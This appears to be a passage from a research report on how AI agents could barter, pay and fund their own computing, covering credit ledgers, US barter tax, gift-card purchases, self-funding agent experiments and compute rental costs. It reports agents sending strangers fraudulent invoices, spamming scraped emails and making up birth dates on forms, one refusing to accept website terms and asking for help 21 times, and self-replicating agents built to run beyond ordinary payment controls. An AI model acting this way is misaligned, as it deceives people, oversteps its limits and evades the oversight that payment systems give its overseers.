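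The same gap affects an agent that has more credits than it needs. Selling access to $10,000 of credits might bring in $500 to $6,000 before the reseller's share, and the provider could cancel the whole balance if it noticed. At the low end, the loss would exceed the 75% lost in converting Robux. An agent that needs the computing can avoid this loss by using the credits itself.

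## How far can services be exchanged without money?

An agent could trade its services directly for something it needs, without an issuer or bank. People rarely barter, however, for reasons the economist William Stanley Jevons explained in 1875.

Jevons begins *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* with Mademoiselle Zélie, a Paris singer who gave a concert in the Society Islands, in the Pacific, for a third of the takings. In the passage, which Fayazmanesh reproduces, her share was three pigs, 23 turkeys, 44 chickens, 5,000 coconuts and a lot of fruit. It might have sold for 4,000 francs at the Paris market, but she was too far away to sell it there.

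Alary (2007), in *Jevons et la genèse de la monnaie*, identifies three obstacles to barter in Jevons's account. The best known is the need for a double coincidence of wants, in which each side wants what the other offers at the same time. Barter also lacks a common measure of value. Traders in 100 services would need 4,950 exchange rates, one for every pair, but with money they would need only 100 prices. Finally, many goods are hard to divide, so the two sides of a swap are rarely equal in value.

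### A ring of three agents

Suppose agent A repairs code and needs a document translated. Agent B translates and needs some data cleaned. Agent C cleans data and needs its code repaired. No two of them can trade, because in every pair only one agent needs what the other offers. All three can get what they need if B translates for A, C cleans data for B and A repairs code for C.

But someone has to spot the ring, and all three agents have to deliver. A shared ledger of credits lets agents trade without arranging every exchange at once. Each agent starts at zero, earns credits by working and is allowed to go into debt. Suppose the translation and the cleaning are worth 10 credits each and the repair is worth 15.

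| Step | A's balance | B's balance | C's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B translates for A | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| C cleans data for B | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| A repairs code for C | +5 | 0 | −5 |

The steps could be weeks apart. The ledger also deals with the other two obstacles, since credits give a common measure and C can owe the 5 left over. The balances always add up to zero because every credit one member holds is another member's debt.

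That is also the weakness, because if A vanishes after the first step, B still has 10 credits and can pass them to C, but A is no longer there to do the work it owes. A ledger replaces the double coincidence of wants with lending, so somebody has to decide who may borrow, how much, and who takes the loss.

### Trade exchanges, time banks and WIR

Commercial trade exchanges run this sort of ledger for businesses. *Bartering?*, a guide on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, explains that the exchange credits the seller's account with the market value of a sale and debits the buyer's. The unit is usually a "trade dollar", valued in US currency. A printer can earn credits by making menus for a restaurant and spend them on a plumber who never buys from the restaurant.

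Time banks value everyone's hours equally, so an hour of gardening earns the same credit as an hour of legal advice. Members don't have to negotiate what each service is worth, but lawyers have little reason to join except goodwill.

The best-studied network is the Swiss Wirtschaftsring ("economic circle"), or WIR, founded in 1934. It is now a bank, and its currency is not backed by Swiss francs, according to *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits* (Stodder and Lietaer, 2016). In the early 2000s it had tens of thousands of small and medium-sized firms as members, and its yearly turnover in WIR was worth more than a billion francs. That is large for a barter network but very small compared with the Swiss economy, which was worth more than 400 billion francs.

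Firms use WIR more in recessions because those short of cash save it by paying in WIR where they can. *Complementary credit networks and macroeconomic stability* (Stodder, 2009) found that WIR, unlike ordinary money, is negatively correlated with GDP in the short run. Stodder and Lietaer add that in recessions larger firms hold bigger WIR balances, while smaller ones spend theirs faster. *Currency Pluralism and Economic Stability* (Kalinowski, 2011) describes how small businesses go back to the franc when conditions improve.

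The WIR network has lasted for decades, but its members still treat WIR partly as a substitute for money they can't get. An agent whose principal has a bank account would have little reason to barter. WIR's history suggests that an agent shut out of banks would barter more willingly, because it is in something like a permanent cash shortage.

### How the US taxes barter

Barter income is taxable in the United States. The IRS's *Topic 420* gives the example of a plumber who does repairs for a dentist in return for dental work. If each service is worth $300, each of them has $300 of income. The current version, *Topic no. 420, Bartering income*, says they must include the fair market value of the services in their income for the year they receive them. According to the IRS's *Bartering Produces Taxable Income and Reporting Requirements*, this applies even to people who are not in business,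 and trade dollars count the same as US dollars.

A barter exchange also has to report its members' trades and their value each year on Form 1099-B, with one copy for the member and one for the IRS. The form requires a name and taxpayer number, so the exchange has to find out who its members are. This is still a much lighter duty than a bank's, because the exchange doesn't have to look for signs of money laundering.

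The IRS defines a barter exchange as any organisation whose members contract with each other, or with it, to trade property or services. A website that matched agents for swaps would probably qualify, although the definition predates such websites. The regulations exclude informal, noncommercial exchanges of similar services, an exception that may cover some time banks.

When two agents swap services directly, no barter exchange reports the trade to the IRS. The agents' principals still owe tax on what they receive, but the IRS would depend on the principals to declare it. If an agent has no principal, it is unclear who would owe the tax.

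### Search gets cheap, choosing less so

Software helps most with the first of Jevons's obstacles. Suppose there are 100 kinds of service, and every agent offers one at random and wants another at random. The chance that a given stranger is a match in both directions is 1 in 9,900. A person would give up, but a program that could check 10,000 agents would find, on average, about one match and about 100 rings of three, in which each agent serves the next. Real wants are less evenly spread, but searching for rings would still find more possible trades than searching for pairs alone.

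An ordinary matching algorithm can do that search. Language models are less reliable at choosing from a long list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may choose better.

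AI models have become much better at bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares 216 people, who played a chip-swapping game in groups of three, with language models given the same starting positions. In the medium-difficulty version, the models captured 62% of the possible gains and the people 59%. One chip had a value that everyone knew, so it could serve as a kind of money.

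*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to testing pure barter. It gave two copies of the same model different stocks of two resources, plus private values for each unit. The agents could exchange up to eight messages to agree a swap, with no money involved. Each agent's gain was the value it placed on what it received minus the value it placed on what it gave up. Each of ten models played 90 markets at each of three levels of information.

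When each agent knew only how the other ranked the two resources, GPT-6 Sol captured 97.7% of the possible gains and Claude Sonnet 5 captured 72.1%. Showing the agents each other's exact values raised Sonnet's result to 85.6% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's to 90.8%. GPT-6 Sol, the stronger model, used the information to seek a bigger share. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, it made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that increased its own gain but reduced the total, up from 0.63.

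When the number of resources rose to ten, exact values helped nearly every model, and GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest total gain that both sides would accept. With exact values, it came close to the maximum possible gain.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem about Jevons's main problem, finding a double coincidence of wants, because each agent started with plenty of what the other preferred. The swap also happened automatically once an offer was accepted, so neither side could cheat.

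In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees in December 2025. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without a set negotiating procedure. Almost none of the trading was barter. Each employee had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. One agent looking for a bicycle offered to include paintings and Halloween decorations, but settled on $65. A free day with somebody's dog was a rare exception to dollar pricing.

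The experiment also shows how uncertain a price can be when agents set it. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger of two Claude models represented the seller and for $38 when the weaker one did. People with the weaker model got worse deals on average, but rated them as equally fair. A barterer would have even less information for judging a deal, because there would be no dollar price to compare.

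### Promises without courts

Most services take time, so one side usually has to deliver first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". In one test, an agent chose routes using four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lying increased, accuracy fell to 62% for the Claude Sonnet models, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Agents acting as competing sellers also matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, without private messages, so going rates among agents may be a poor guide to a service's value.

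In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied whether agents make and keep bargains without being instructed to. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents and lasting up to 25 days. Agents used "energy" to keep running, earned it by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and dropped out when they ran out. They could send energy to each other, but nothing forced them to keep a promise.

In a separate world with no paid work, the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing. With paid work available, agents in the 12 main worlds made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, about 14% of the 944 units they earned. Agents in two of those worlds made no transfers. Of the 34 transfers to agents that could not cover the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it.

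Some of their deals were real barter. Where an elected agent assigned the work, candidates promised tasks in return for votes, and Zhang and Shang confirmed eight completed exchanges. Across all 24 worlds, they counted 54 promises of access to work, of which agents kept 15. Only two promises met the strict test for a breach, meaning that the candidate won, controlled the tasks and still withheld the promised one. One of the two candidates later wrote, "I made you a promise and I broke it". The other 37 promises were neither kept nor clearly broken, so a trading partner could not have counted on them.

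Paid work between agents has similar problems. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents hired each other for tasks such as data analysis and editing. The buyer had to pay at least half of the agreed price and decided how much of the rest to pay after seeing the work. Trade produced gains, but settlement problems persisted. The agents also formed pairs that bought from each other, which suggests that they valued known partners.

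Agreement can also be a poor sign of value. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents negotiated for six simulated countries, and the simulation carried out their deals as far as production capacity allowed. A model given a plain prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on the final economic index. An agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8.

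Agents can limit the risk from default by trading in small instalments, such as an hour of server time for one bug fix, so that neither ever owes the other much. This works when the services are easy to divide and the partners expect to trade again.

### A currency for agents only

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes giving agents a currency of their own. It calls a set of linked markets in which agents trade a "sandbox economy", and classifies such economies by whether someone designed them and how easily problems spread between them and the human economy. In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for agent currency from the other, and later spends it on a request its user cares about more.

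They want to protect people from the agents' markets, not to avoid financial controls. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden fall in share prices, and argue that a separate currency could partly insulate everyone else from a similar accident. The currency would have to work within financial regulation, perhaps with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money.

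Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents also deal with people and ordinary businesses. Exchange between the two currencies would be a natural place for checks, like the crypto exchanges Denton relies on. But they expect agents to trade in the existing economy unless a separate one is deliberately designed. A separate currency would therefore be a policy choice that many parties would have to coordinate on.

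Agents that have a currency also won't necessarily use it well. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated town with wages, businesses and a fixed stock of money. When they gave 20 of the agents a cash grant, 96.7% of it was still unspent 311 time steps later.

### Would barter turn into something regulators can reach?

Barter among agents arguably works as a way around regulation only while it stays small. To grow, it would need a ledger, the ledger's credits would become a currency, and whoever ran it would become an issuer that the authorities could regulate. WIR fits this pattern well, having gone from a credit circle to a bank. Similarly, Linden Lab took on financial duties to keep its game currency exchangeable for dollars.

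Economists have long disagreed about whether money needs an issuer. Carl Menger answered Jevons by arguing that money emerges without anyone designing it, as traders come to accept whatever sells most easily. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) reviews simulations going back to 1990 in which learning programs likewise settle on one good as a means of payment. It criticises the simulations for treating money as only a medium of exchange and for including little about institutions. They can't show who would control the good that the programs settle on.

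For today's agents, the obvious candidates are compute credits and stablecoins, which both have issuers. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a money that emerged the way Menger described could in principle do without one. A group of agents could also keep their ledger on a public blockchain, with no company in charge.

However, members of that ledger could borrow and then disappear. If every new member can borrow 10 credits, an agent that creates 1,000 accounts can take 10,000 credits' worth of services and never repay them. The group could check who its members are, but that requires an organisation that knows something about them. It could demand a deposit, but that brings back money or crypto. Or it could ban debt, but then somebody has to create the first credits. Reputation helps only after an account has built up a record, and an agent could build one to abuse it later.

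The operator of a barter exchange isn't automatically a regulated firm. Trade credits that members earn by working don't fit the US definition of prepaid access well, because nobody has paid funds in advance. If the credits change hands at a steady dollar value, they look more like the convertible virtual currency in FinCEN's 2013 guidance, and the operator might count as its administrator. This is an inference from the general rules. Tax reporting obligations are more certain, because they apply to a barter exchange regardless of what its credits are worth outside it.

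The argument is therefore fairly strong for large networks of strangers and weak for small groups. *The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (2025) argues that economic life began with long-term give and take between people who knew each other, not with barter. This needs only a record of who did what for whom, which software can easily keep. Two agents that trade bug fixes for server time every week use no currency and have no issuer, so the authorities would have to deal with the agents' principals or the company that runs the server.

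## What do AI agents already pay for with these instruments?

Barter between agents still happens mostly in research simulations. Agents can already buy gift cards, though earning money to spend has proved much harder. Two online sellers, Bitrefill and Cryptorefills, let agents pay with stablecoins for gift cards, phone top-ups and mobile data, in some cases without a customer account.

### A $25 Amazon card

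Bitrefill resells closed-loop gift cards from more than 1,500 brands, including Amazon, Apple, Steam and Uber. *Bitrefill Plugin*, from the blockchain Base, describes how an AI assistant can shop there using its user's crypto wallet. The assistant pays in USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

Suppose a user asks for a $25 Amazon card. The purchase goes as follows:

1. **Sign-in.** The assistant uses the wallet to sign a message from Bitrefill. This proves control of the wallet without giving a name, and opens a session of about two hours.
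2. **Quote.** The assistant finds the card, checks that it is in stock in the right amount and creates an order. Bitrefill fixes the price for a limited time.
3. **Approval.** The assistant shows the user the product, the card's value and the exact total, and asks for explicit permission to pay.
4. **Payment.** The wallet sends the USDC, with a maximum set just above the quoted price.
5. **Delivery.** The assistant checks the order until the code arrives, often within seconds. Bitrefill releases the code only to the wallet that paid.

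An assistant can also pay for each search or other step without signing in. Each one costs $0.001 or $0.002, which is too small for an ordinary card payment.

The delivered code works much like one on a card bought at a supermarket, but Bitrefill's record of the sale may link the purchase to a wallet address instead of a bank customer.

The approval in step 3 is advice to whoever sets up the assistant. Base also tells users with Bitrefill accounts not to let their assistant use the purchasing tool without asking. Bitrefill's *eCommerce MCP Server*, the company's guide for those users, likewise has a person confirm the purchase and payment, but notes that a connected wallet can pay directly. Cryptorefills advertises "fully autonomous purchasing" from a catalogue of more than 10,500 brands, with no account or API key. Whether a person approves each card therefore seems to depend mainly on the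 settings of the assistant and the wallet.

How many cards agents have bought in this way is unclear.

### What the sellers' terms require

Bitrefill's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) set spending limits that rise as the company learns more about the customer.

| Customer | What Bitrefill asks for | Daily limit | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | A working email address or phone number | $500 | $1,000 |
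| Basic account | A verified email address | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Verified account | Government photo ID, proof of address and a live selfie | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Someone with only an email address can spend up to $10,000 a month at Bitrefill. No single card can exceed $2,000, which is also the US threshold for exempt closed-loop products, though Bitrefill's terms don't give that as the reason. Bitrefill sets limits for verified companies case by case and can apply different limits to particular products.

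Bitrefill lets customers buy without an ID, but it monitors purchases, reports suspicious ones to the authorities and can demand identity documents at any time. Bitrefill's *Is there a purchasing/top up limit?* repeats a ban on using several accounts to get round the limits. Customers who break the ban risk suspension until they complete the identity checks.

The terms date from September 2024 and were written for customers who supply an email address or phone number if they have no account. Base's sample order contains only the product and its value, so the wallet seems to replace both. Presumably the $500 and $1,000 limits still apply, but they are harder to enforce per customer when customers are identified by wallet address, because one person can have many wallets.

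Cryptorefills' description of its service for agents lists no spending limits or identity checks, though the service may have some. Developers can learn much more about Bitrefill's limits and checks.

### Company cards and accounts

A simpler option for a business is to give its agent a company card. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate, which provide financial services to businesses, are introducing cards that agents can use to pay suppliers, book travel and buy supplies. The business sets spending limits, restricts which merchants the agent can pay and decides which purchases need approval.

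Ant International, a payments company, has introduced an account that an agent can hold on behalf of a business. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), Ant verifies which agent is using the account and monitors its transactions as they happen, and the business can step in at any point. Ant also promises to cover all losses if the agent is tricked by a malicious prompt or misreads an instruction. Nobody offers similar coverage to buyers of gift card codes, and Ant says no other payments firm offers it either.

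These products keep an identified business behind the agent, even in the boldest marketing. Meow, a company that offers business bank accounts, announced in May 2026 that an agent could form a limited liability company and open an account for it in one conversation. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, writes that each agent could have its own company, account and card. The agent's company would be a legal entity that the bank can identify. A person also still takes part, since the announcement describes the agent as walking "you" through the steps.

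Smaller card services also rely on regulated firms. In its terms, agentcard, a supplier of cards for agents, describes itself as a software interface to an existing card programme, not a bank. It prohibits users from evading identity rules or issuing cards to shell accounts to hide the real owner.

Having a card doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that had $250 in a Meow account and $100 on a virtual Visa card. It created a card through Meow but couldn't get the security code, because that part of Meow's system was broken. Its session with the Visa card service then expired, and it logged back in under an email address with an empty wallet. A bank transfer also failed at first because the agent had no login for the underlying bank, so it emailed the seller to ask for transfer instructions. The balance ended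 the day $99.50 lower, the price of what it was trying to buy, so the payment evidently went through.

These were ordinary technical faults that better software should fix. A stablecoin wallet avoids most of them, which may explain its appeal to developers better than any wish to escape regulation.

### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source program for running an agent that is supposed to pay for its own computing. The program creates a crypto wallet when it first runs. The agent can then use stablecoins to buy server time and model use from a related service, Conway Cloud.

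Conway Research's *Automaton* describes what the program does as the credits run down. The agent first switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. It then cuts model use to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue. When the balance reaches zero, the agent stops. An agent that does well can start a copy of itself and put money in the copy's wallet.

The written rules require agents to earn money honestly and to accept being shut down rather than cause harm. They also give the creator full rights to inspect changes to the program. The creator can add funds too, so an automaton can keep running without earning anything.

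Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article for the crypto publication Bankless, that Conway Cloud sells computing without an account or identity check. That goes further than buying a gift card, because an agent needs computing to keep running. Christopher adds that whether the service works at any meaningful scale was "yet to be verified". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the project because agents like these operate with too little human oversight, however elegant the mechanism.

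Wen has made larger claims, saying in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) that thousands of automatons were running and that they used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes. These claims describe activity and spending, and neither Christopher nor TBPN Digest gives an earnings figure for any automaton. Wen was vague about which ways of making money worked, arguing that a successful agent would not advertise its methods. Human traders also keep their methods secret, but this leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

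According to the interview, Wen paid for at least some of the servers. Wen had loaded the credits personally and had reached the limit on several credit cards. So although the agents could pay without identifying themselves, a named person with ordinary bank cards paid for part of their computing.

### $50 in 79 days

The most detailed public record of an AI agent's income comes from the agent itself, which is called sami. It appears to be one of six agents in a Japanese research project. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to study lifelike behaviour in AI agents by giving them memory, internet access, a means of payment and a limited budget.

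sami started on 27 March 2026. sami openlife (2026), in *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget*, reported that it had $600 and 27 days to become self-supporting. In the first four days it submitted code for rewards worth up to $375, but the repository disappeared, and it earned nothing.

The later account, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, describes one success, a $50 payment from a client for a bot in the second week. Two publishing sites, dev.to and Zenn, banned or suspended the agent's accounts without giving a reason, and a third limited how much it could post. An online market for agents' work rejected all its bids, and a listing on another brought no jobs. All five channels had closed or become unproductive within 40 days.

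At $30 a day in costs and about $0.63 a day in income, the agent covered roughly 2% of its expenses. The cost figure may not reflect measured spending, however. On day 58, sami had put its budget at $15 a day and its total cost at $870. Both that total and the later 79-day total equal the daily budget multiplied by the number of days. At $15 a day throughout, the 79 days would have cost $1,185, and the agent's $50 of income would have covered about 4%.

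The agent's original $600 also cannot have covered its spending, since even the lower total for day 58 exceeds that sum plus everything it earned. Someone must have added money, which the agent confirms in samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* by accepting a reviewer's objection that its budget came from outside.

A very different version spread online. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, five of the six agents ran out of money while sami survived by freelancing, but Enterprise DNA warned that its only source was a thread on X. The agent was still writing in August, as samiopenlife's *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* shows, because somebody was paying for it.

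Other public ledgers start in a similar way. Zero Human Corp's *Week 1* reports that eight agents with a credit card completed 388 tasks in 72 hours. By the end of the week they had spent $1,154 and earned nothing. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an agent with a $100 prepaid card and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. A person had set up the accounts and handled the banking steps that the agent could not legally take itself. On day 2 the agent had no revenue, and it had found another AI selling similar products that still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

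All of these experiments are self-reported, and the people who publish them want an audience. That would normally give them a reason to exaggerate their success, but they report almost none.

### Larger tests in 2026

In its first test, in July, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT 5.6 Sol 24 hours to expand an existing iPhone app. The agent improved the code but could not post on sites such as Reddit or set up advertisements. It spent $99.50 on a service that supplies app testers and offered the testers an incentive to buy the app. It made no new revenue and lost $447 in total. Only $99.50 left its accounts, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

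A follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each, along with a computer, a bank account and the ability to take card payments. It told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The models cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on purchases.

Several agents were idle for most of the test, one of them for over 40 hours straight, while others took harmful actions. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and sent them repeated advertisements. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's code. When its email provider blocked it, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok sent another $81 of invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

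Without that intervention, a few recipients might have paid, and the revenue would have made the test look like a modest success. Zero revenue is therefore a fair measure of what the agents earned honestly, but it does not show how much an unsupervised agent could collect by deceiving people.

The newest test used the strongest public models. On 30 November, Andon Labs, an AI safety company that lets agents run real businesses, had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each business began with $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and could take card payments (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers.

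The businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742 in total, which implies that they spent about $3,568 and that revenue covered 23% of it. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, and its revenue covered about 41% of its businesses' spending. It sold mainly funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but advertising cost more than the sales brought in. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little.

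None of these figures includes the cost of running the models, which Qu and colleagues count among the expenses a self-funding agent has to cover, so the true losses were larger. But 77 hours is very little time for a new business to recover its advertising costs, and Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to profitability.

Signing up for services caused trouble that no payment method would have solved. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up birth dates on forms, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do. Similar obstacles had closed most of sami's channels. These agents had a bank account and still struggled, so the lack of an account is probably not the main reason that agents without one earn so little.

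| Agents | Who provided the money? | Period | Revenue | Reported costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sami | An outside funder, apparently the research project | 79 days | $50 | About $2,370 |
| Zero Human Corp's eight agents | The company, by credit card | One week | $0 | $1,154 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Bottleneck Labs | 24 hours | $0 | $447 |
| Seven models | Bottleneck Labs | Up to 72 hours | $0 from customers | About $3,160 |
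| 15 businesses | Andon Labs | 77 hours | $825.91 | About $3,568, without the cost of the models |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | About four weeks | $5,700 | Over $16,000 |

The café in the last row had human staff and a Gemini agent as manager. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent secured permits and hired people competently, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Part of the money went on setting up the café, so the first month's results may understate how well it will do. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs predicted in an interview with Fortune (2026) that companies with almost no human staff would undercut existing ones. Petersson builds such companies, and the café's sales so far do not support the prediction.

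### Where agents have made money

Anthropic's office shop is the best counterexample. In the first phase, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, a Claude-based agent ran a small kiosk in the company's San Francisco office. The kiosk lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable in a second phase, which used stronger models and more elaborate software and added locations in New York and London.

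The improvement shows that losses are not inevitable. But the kiosk had a ready supply of customers in its owner's offices, and Anthropic itself reported the profit. The Decoder's account refers to margins, which may leave out computing costs. An agent selling to strangers online has to find its customers, and advertising pushed Claude Fable 5.2's businesses into loss.

In 2025, agents in AI Village, a public project in which agents pursue long-running goals, made $200 by selling their own merchandise. Many of the buyers were already watching the project. The agents also raised $2,000 for charity, though people actively helped them in the chat.

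## Could an agent keep running without touching a regulated payment rail?

An AI agent that sells its work for stablecoins and rents a server with them doesn't need an account with a bank, card issuer or crypto exchange. But regulated firms are nearly always involved somewhere in the chain. The agent's client probably bought the tokens through an exchange, and the company that owns the server pays its electricity bill from a bank account.

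Denton's idea of payments as an off-switch suggests a narrower test, which is whether a regulated firm could find a payment by the agent and refuse it. An agent that no such firm can reach might still depend on an issuer that can cancel its balance, or on a person who can stop helping. Either can shut the agent down, though neither has a bank's legal duties.

To keep running, the agent has to earn something of value, store it, convert it into a form a computing company accepts, and spend it before its current computing time runs out.

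### Earning

A client can pay an agent in stablecoins, gift card codes or services. Stablecoins suit the agent best, because a client who sends a gift card code still knows the code and could spend the balance before the agent does, and barter works mainly between a few partners who trade repeatedly.

None of these payments makes the agent a customer of a regulated firm, but the agent can't sell to anyone who wants to pay by card. To accept cards, it would need an account with a payment company, which needs a named person or business to pay. Most of the agents in the business tests described earlier could take card payments and still found few customers, and an agent without a bank account would have a smaller group to sell to.

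An agent depends on other people more at this stage than at any other. Somebody has to want its work, and the websites where it looks for customers can ban it, as several banned sami.

*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. The model made nothing in any of its four runs. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Andon Labs' November test but still lost money.

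These results mostly concern honest work. Fraud might pay better, but victims' complaints would give issuers and the police a reason to look for the agent.

### Storing

Holding a balance is the easiest stage for a small agent. At $30 a day, the figure in sami's 79-day ledger, an agent needs $900 to run for a month. One US closed-loop card could hold that, and so could a stablecoin wallet whose keys only the agent controls. Most compute credits expire after a year, which hardly matters to an agent that spends its balance every month. A sudden fall in game item prices would matter to such an agent if it kept its balance in those items.

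A regulated firm is involved only if the agent keeps its money on an open-loop card or with an exchange. But there is almost always an issuer that can cancel the card, void the credits or, with many stablecoins, freeze the tokens.

The agent also has to store its codes and keys somewhere, usually on someone else's server. Whoever controls that server may be able to read the keys and empty the agent's wallet, even though no bank holds it.

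### Converting

Each conversion needs someone willing to make the trade. Bitrefill sells gift cards for stablecoins, subject to its own limits and checks. To exchange a gift card for something more flexible, the agent has to find a dealer or private buyer, who will want a discount. If the agent needs dollars in a bank account, a regulated firm has to provide the account.

Retail gift cards are of little use to an agent that needs computing. A clothing chain's card cannot be used to buy server time, and using a Target card to buy phones for resale would require runners and warehouses, as in the gift card cases. Compute credits would be ideal, but providers ban transferring them and the informal resellers are unreliable.

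An agent can skip conversion, and its cost, if its client pays in a stablecoin that its computing supplier accepts. It can then also do without most of the instruments described in the earlier sections.

Software for moving assets is becoming easier for agents to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let an agent carry out transactions rather than just read data. The institute did not check whether the tools worked as described.

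### Spending on computing

An agent can buy access to a model from an AI company, or it can rent hardware and run a model itself. Buying access is much cheaper for a small agent, but the AI company sees the requests, keeps the account and can close it.

If the agent ran its own model, it would no longer depend on a model provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the agent would not need to steal one. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

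The hardware is expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. A typical AI server has eight chips, so a 30-day month costs:

8 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2.95 = $16,992

That is about $566 a day, or 19 times the small agent's whole budget. One H100 would cost about $71 a day and could run only a fairly small model. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at $9.52 an hour each, would cost about $54,800 a month.

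In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, the monthly bill would be about $15,800 or $20,300. The cost may fall further, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. However, the H100 price rose 2.1% in the week to 28 November.

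One server may also have too little memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up about 5,000 gigabytes and need eight such servers, at roughly $136,000 a month. Many open-weight models are far smaller, but an agent running on one may be less able to earn enough to rent its server.

Payment law generally does not require companies that rent out servers to identify their customers, but many ask for a payment card anyway. Conway Cloud does not, but a bank could still have stopped some of the agents there, without knowing they existed, by refusing Sigil Wen's credit cards.

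### What conversion losses add to the bill

An agent has to earn more than its running cost if it loses value on the way. The calculation is:

income needed = running cost ÷ (share kept at the first conversion × share kept at the second × …)

Suppose an agent costs $30 a day to run. It sells what it earns for 80% of face value, then loses 5% of the proceeds when it exchanges them for something its computing supplier accepts. To cover its costs, it must earn $30 ÷ (0.80 × 0.95), or about $39.50 in face value, each day. These rates are illustrative.

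The table applies the formula to other routes. Only the Robux rate comes from a real market.

| Route | Share that reaches the computing bill | Daily income needed |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepts what the client pays | 100% | $30.00 |
| One exchange at 95% | 95% | $31.58 |
| One sale at 80%, then an exchange at 95% | 76% | $39.47 |
| Two sales at 80%, then an exchange at 95% | 60.8% | $49.34 |
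| Robux, if the agent could cash out | 24.5% | $122.45 |

Issuers can also cancel balances. If the agent in the worked example lost one balance in ten this way, it would need about $43.90 a day on average. It would also need a reserve, preferably in more than one place, because an agent that loses its only balance cannot keep running, even if it brings in enough on average.

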